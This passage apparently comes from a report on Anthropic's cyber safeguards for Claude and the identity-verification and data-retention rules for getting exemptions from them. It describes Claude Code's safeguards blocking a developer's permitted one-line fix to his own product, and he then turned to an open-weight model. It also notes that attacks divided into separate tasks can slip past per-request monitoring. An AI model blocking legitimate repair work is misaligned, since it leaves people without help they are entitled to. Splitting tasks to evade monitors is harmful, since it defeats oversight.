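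In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a blog post from 19 November, a product engineer argues against these safeguards. He asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in his own product. Claude Code found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, but the safeguards then stopped the work. To get an exemption, he would have had to wait several business days, show a passport or identity card and give up any exemption from data retention, with no guarantee of approval. Instead he used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model hosted in the European Union, which confirmed the flaw and helped him fix it. He points out that criminals can use such models too.

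Approval is sometimes faster. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and the programme approved the same afternoon. That was in the programme's early weeks, and one case is weak evidence of the usual wait. Even a short wait matters to someone whose systems are under attack, so security teams would benefit from applying before they need access.

Identity checks are harder to judge. Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares them with the rules that make banks verify their customers, and argues that people shouldn't be able to do offensive security research from anonymous accounts. The engineer points to kitchen knives, which can also hurt people but which he can buy without applying. The bank comparison seems to fit writing exploits better, and the knife comparison a one-line repair to one's own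 product. Checks also deter a criminal with a stolen account much less than an employee with a reputation to lose. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* warns that some users may leave, as this engineer did for his repair.

Anthropic keeps data for 30 days mainly because some attacks, like the divided tasks in the Trajectory Labs test, are visible only across many requests. It also uses the data to find and reduce false positives. It doesn't train new models on the data, and it logs every time an employee looks at it. A company with trade secrets or patients' records may still be unable to accept 30-day retention. In July, Anthropic advised API customers with a zero-retention agreement to set up a separate workspace with retention turned on.

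By November Anthropic had relaxed this requirement. It was introducing a system that stores the data on the customer's own infrastructure and runs the safety monitoring there. Until that system is ready, eligible members of the cyber programme who already have a zero-retention agreement can keep that agreement, even for Mythos 5.2.

Verification makes most sense for people who lose hours a week to the safeguards, because they will soon recover the time spent applying. The programme is also meant for security professionals, but many of the people who repair security flaws are ordinary programmers who do it a few times a year. Narrower rules are more useful to them because they don't have to apply for anything. Those rules don't help the research biologist, because Anthropic still doesn't want to allow her work by default. Opus 5 may not be good enough for that work either, so she depends on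 the life sciences programme accepting her.
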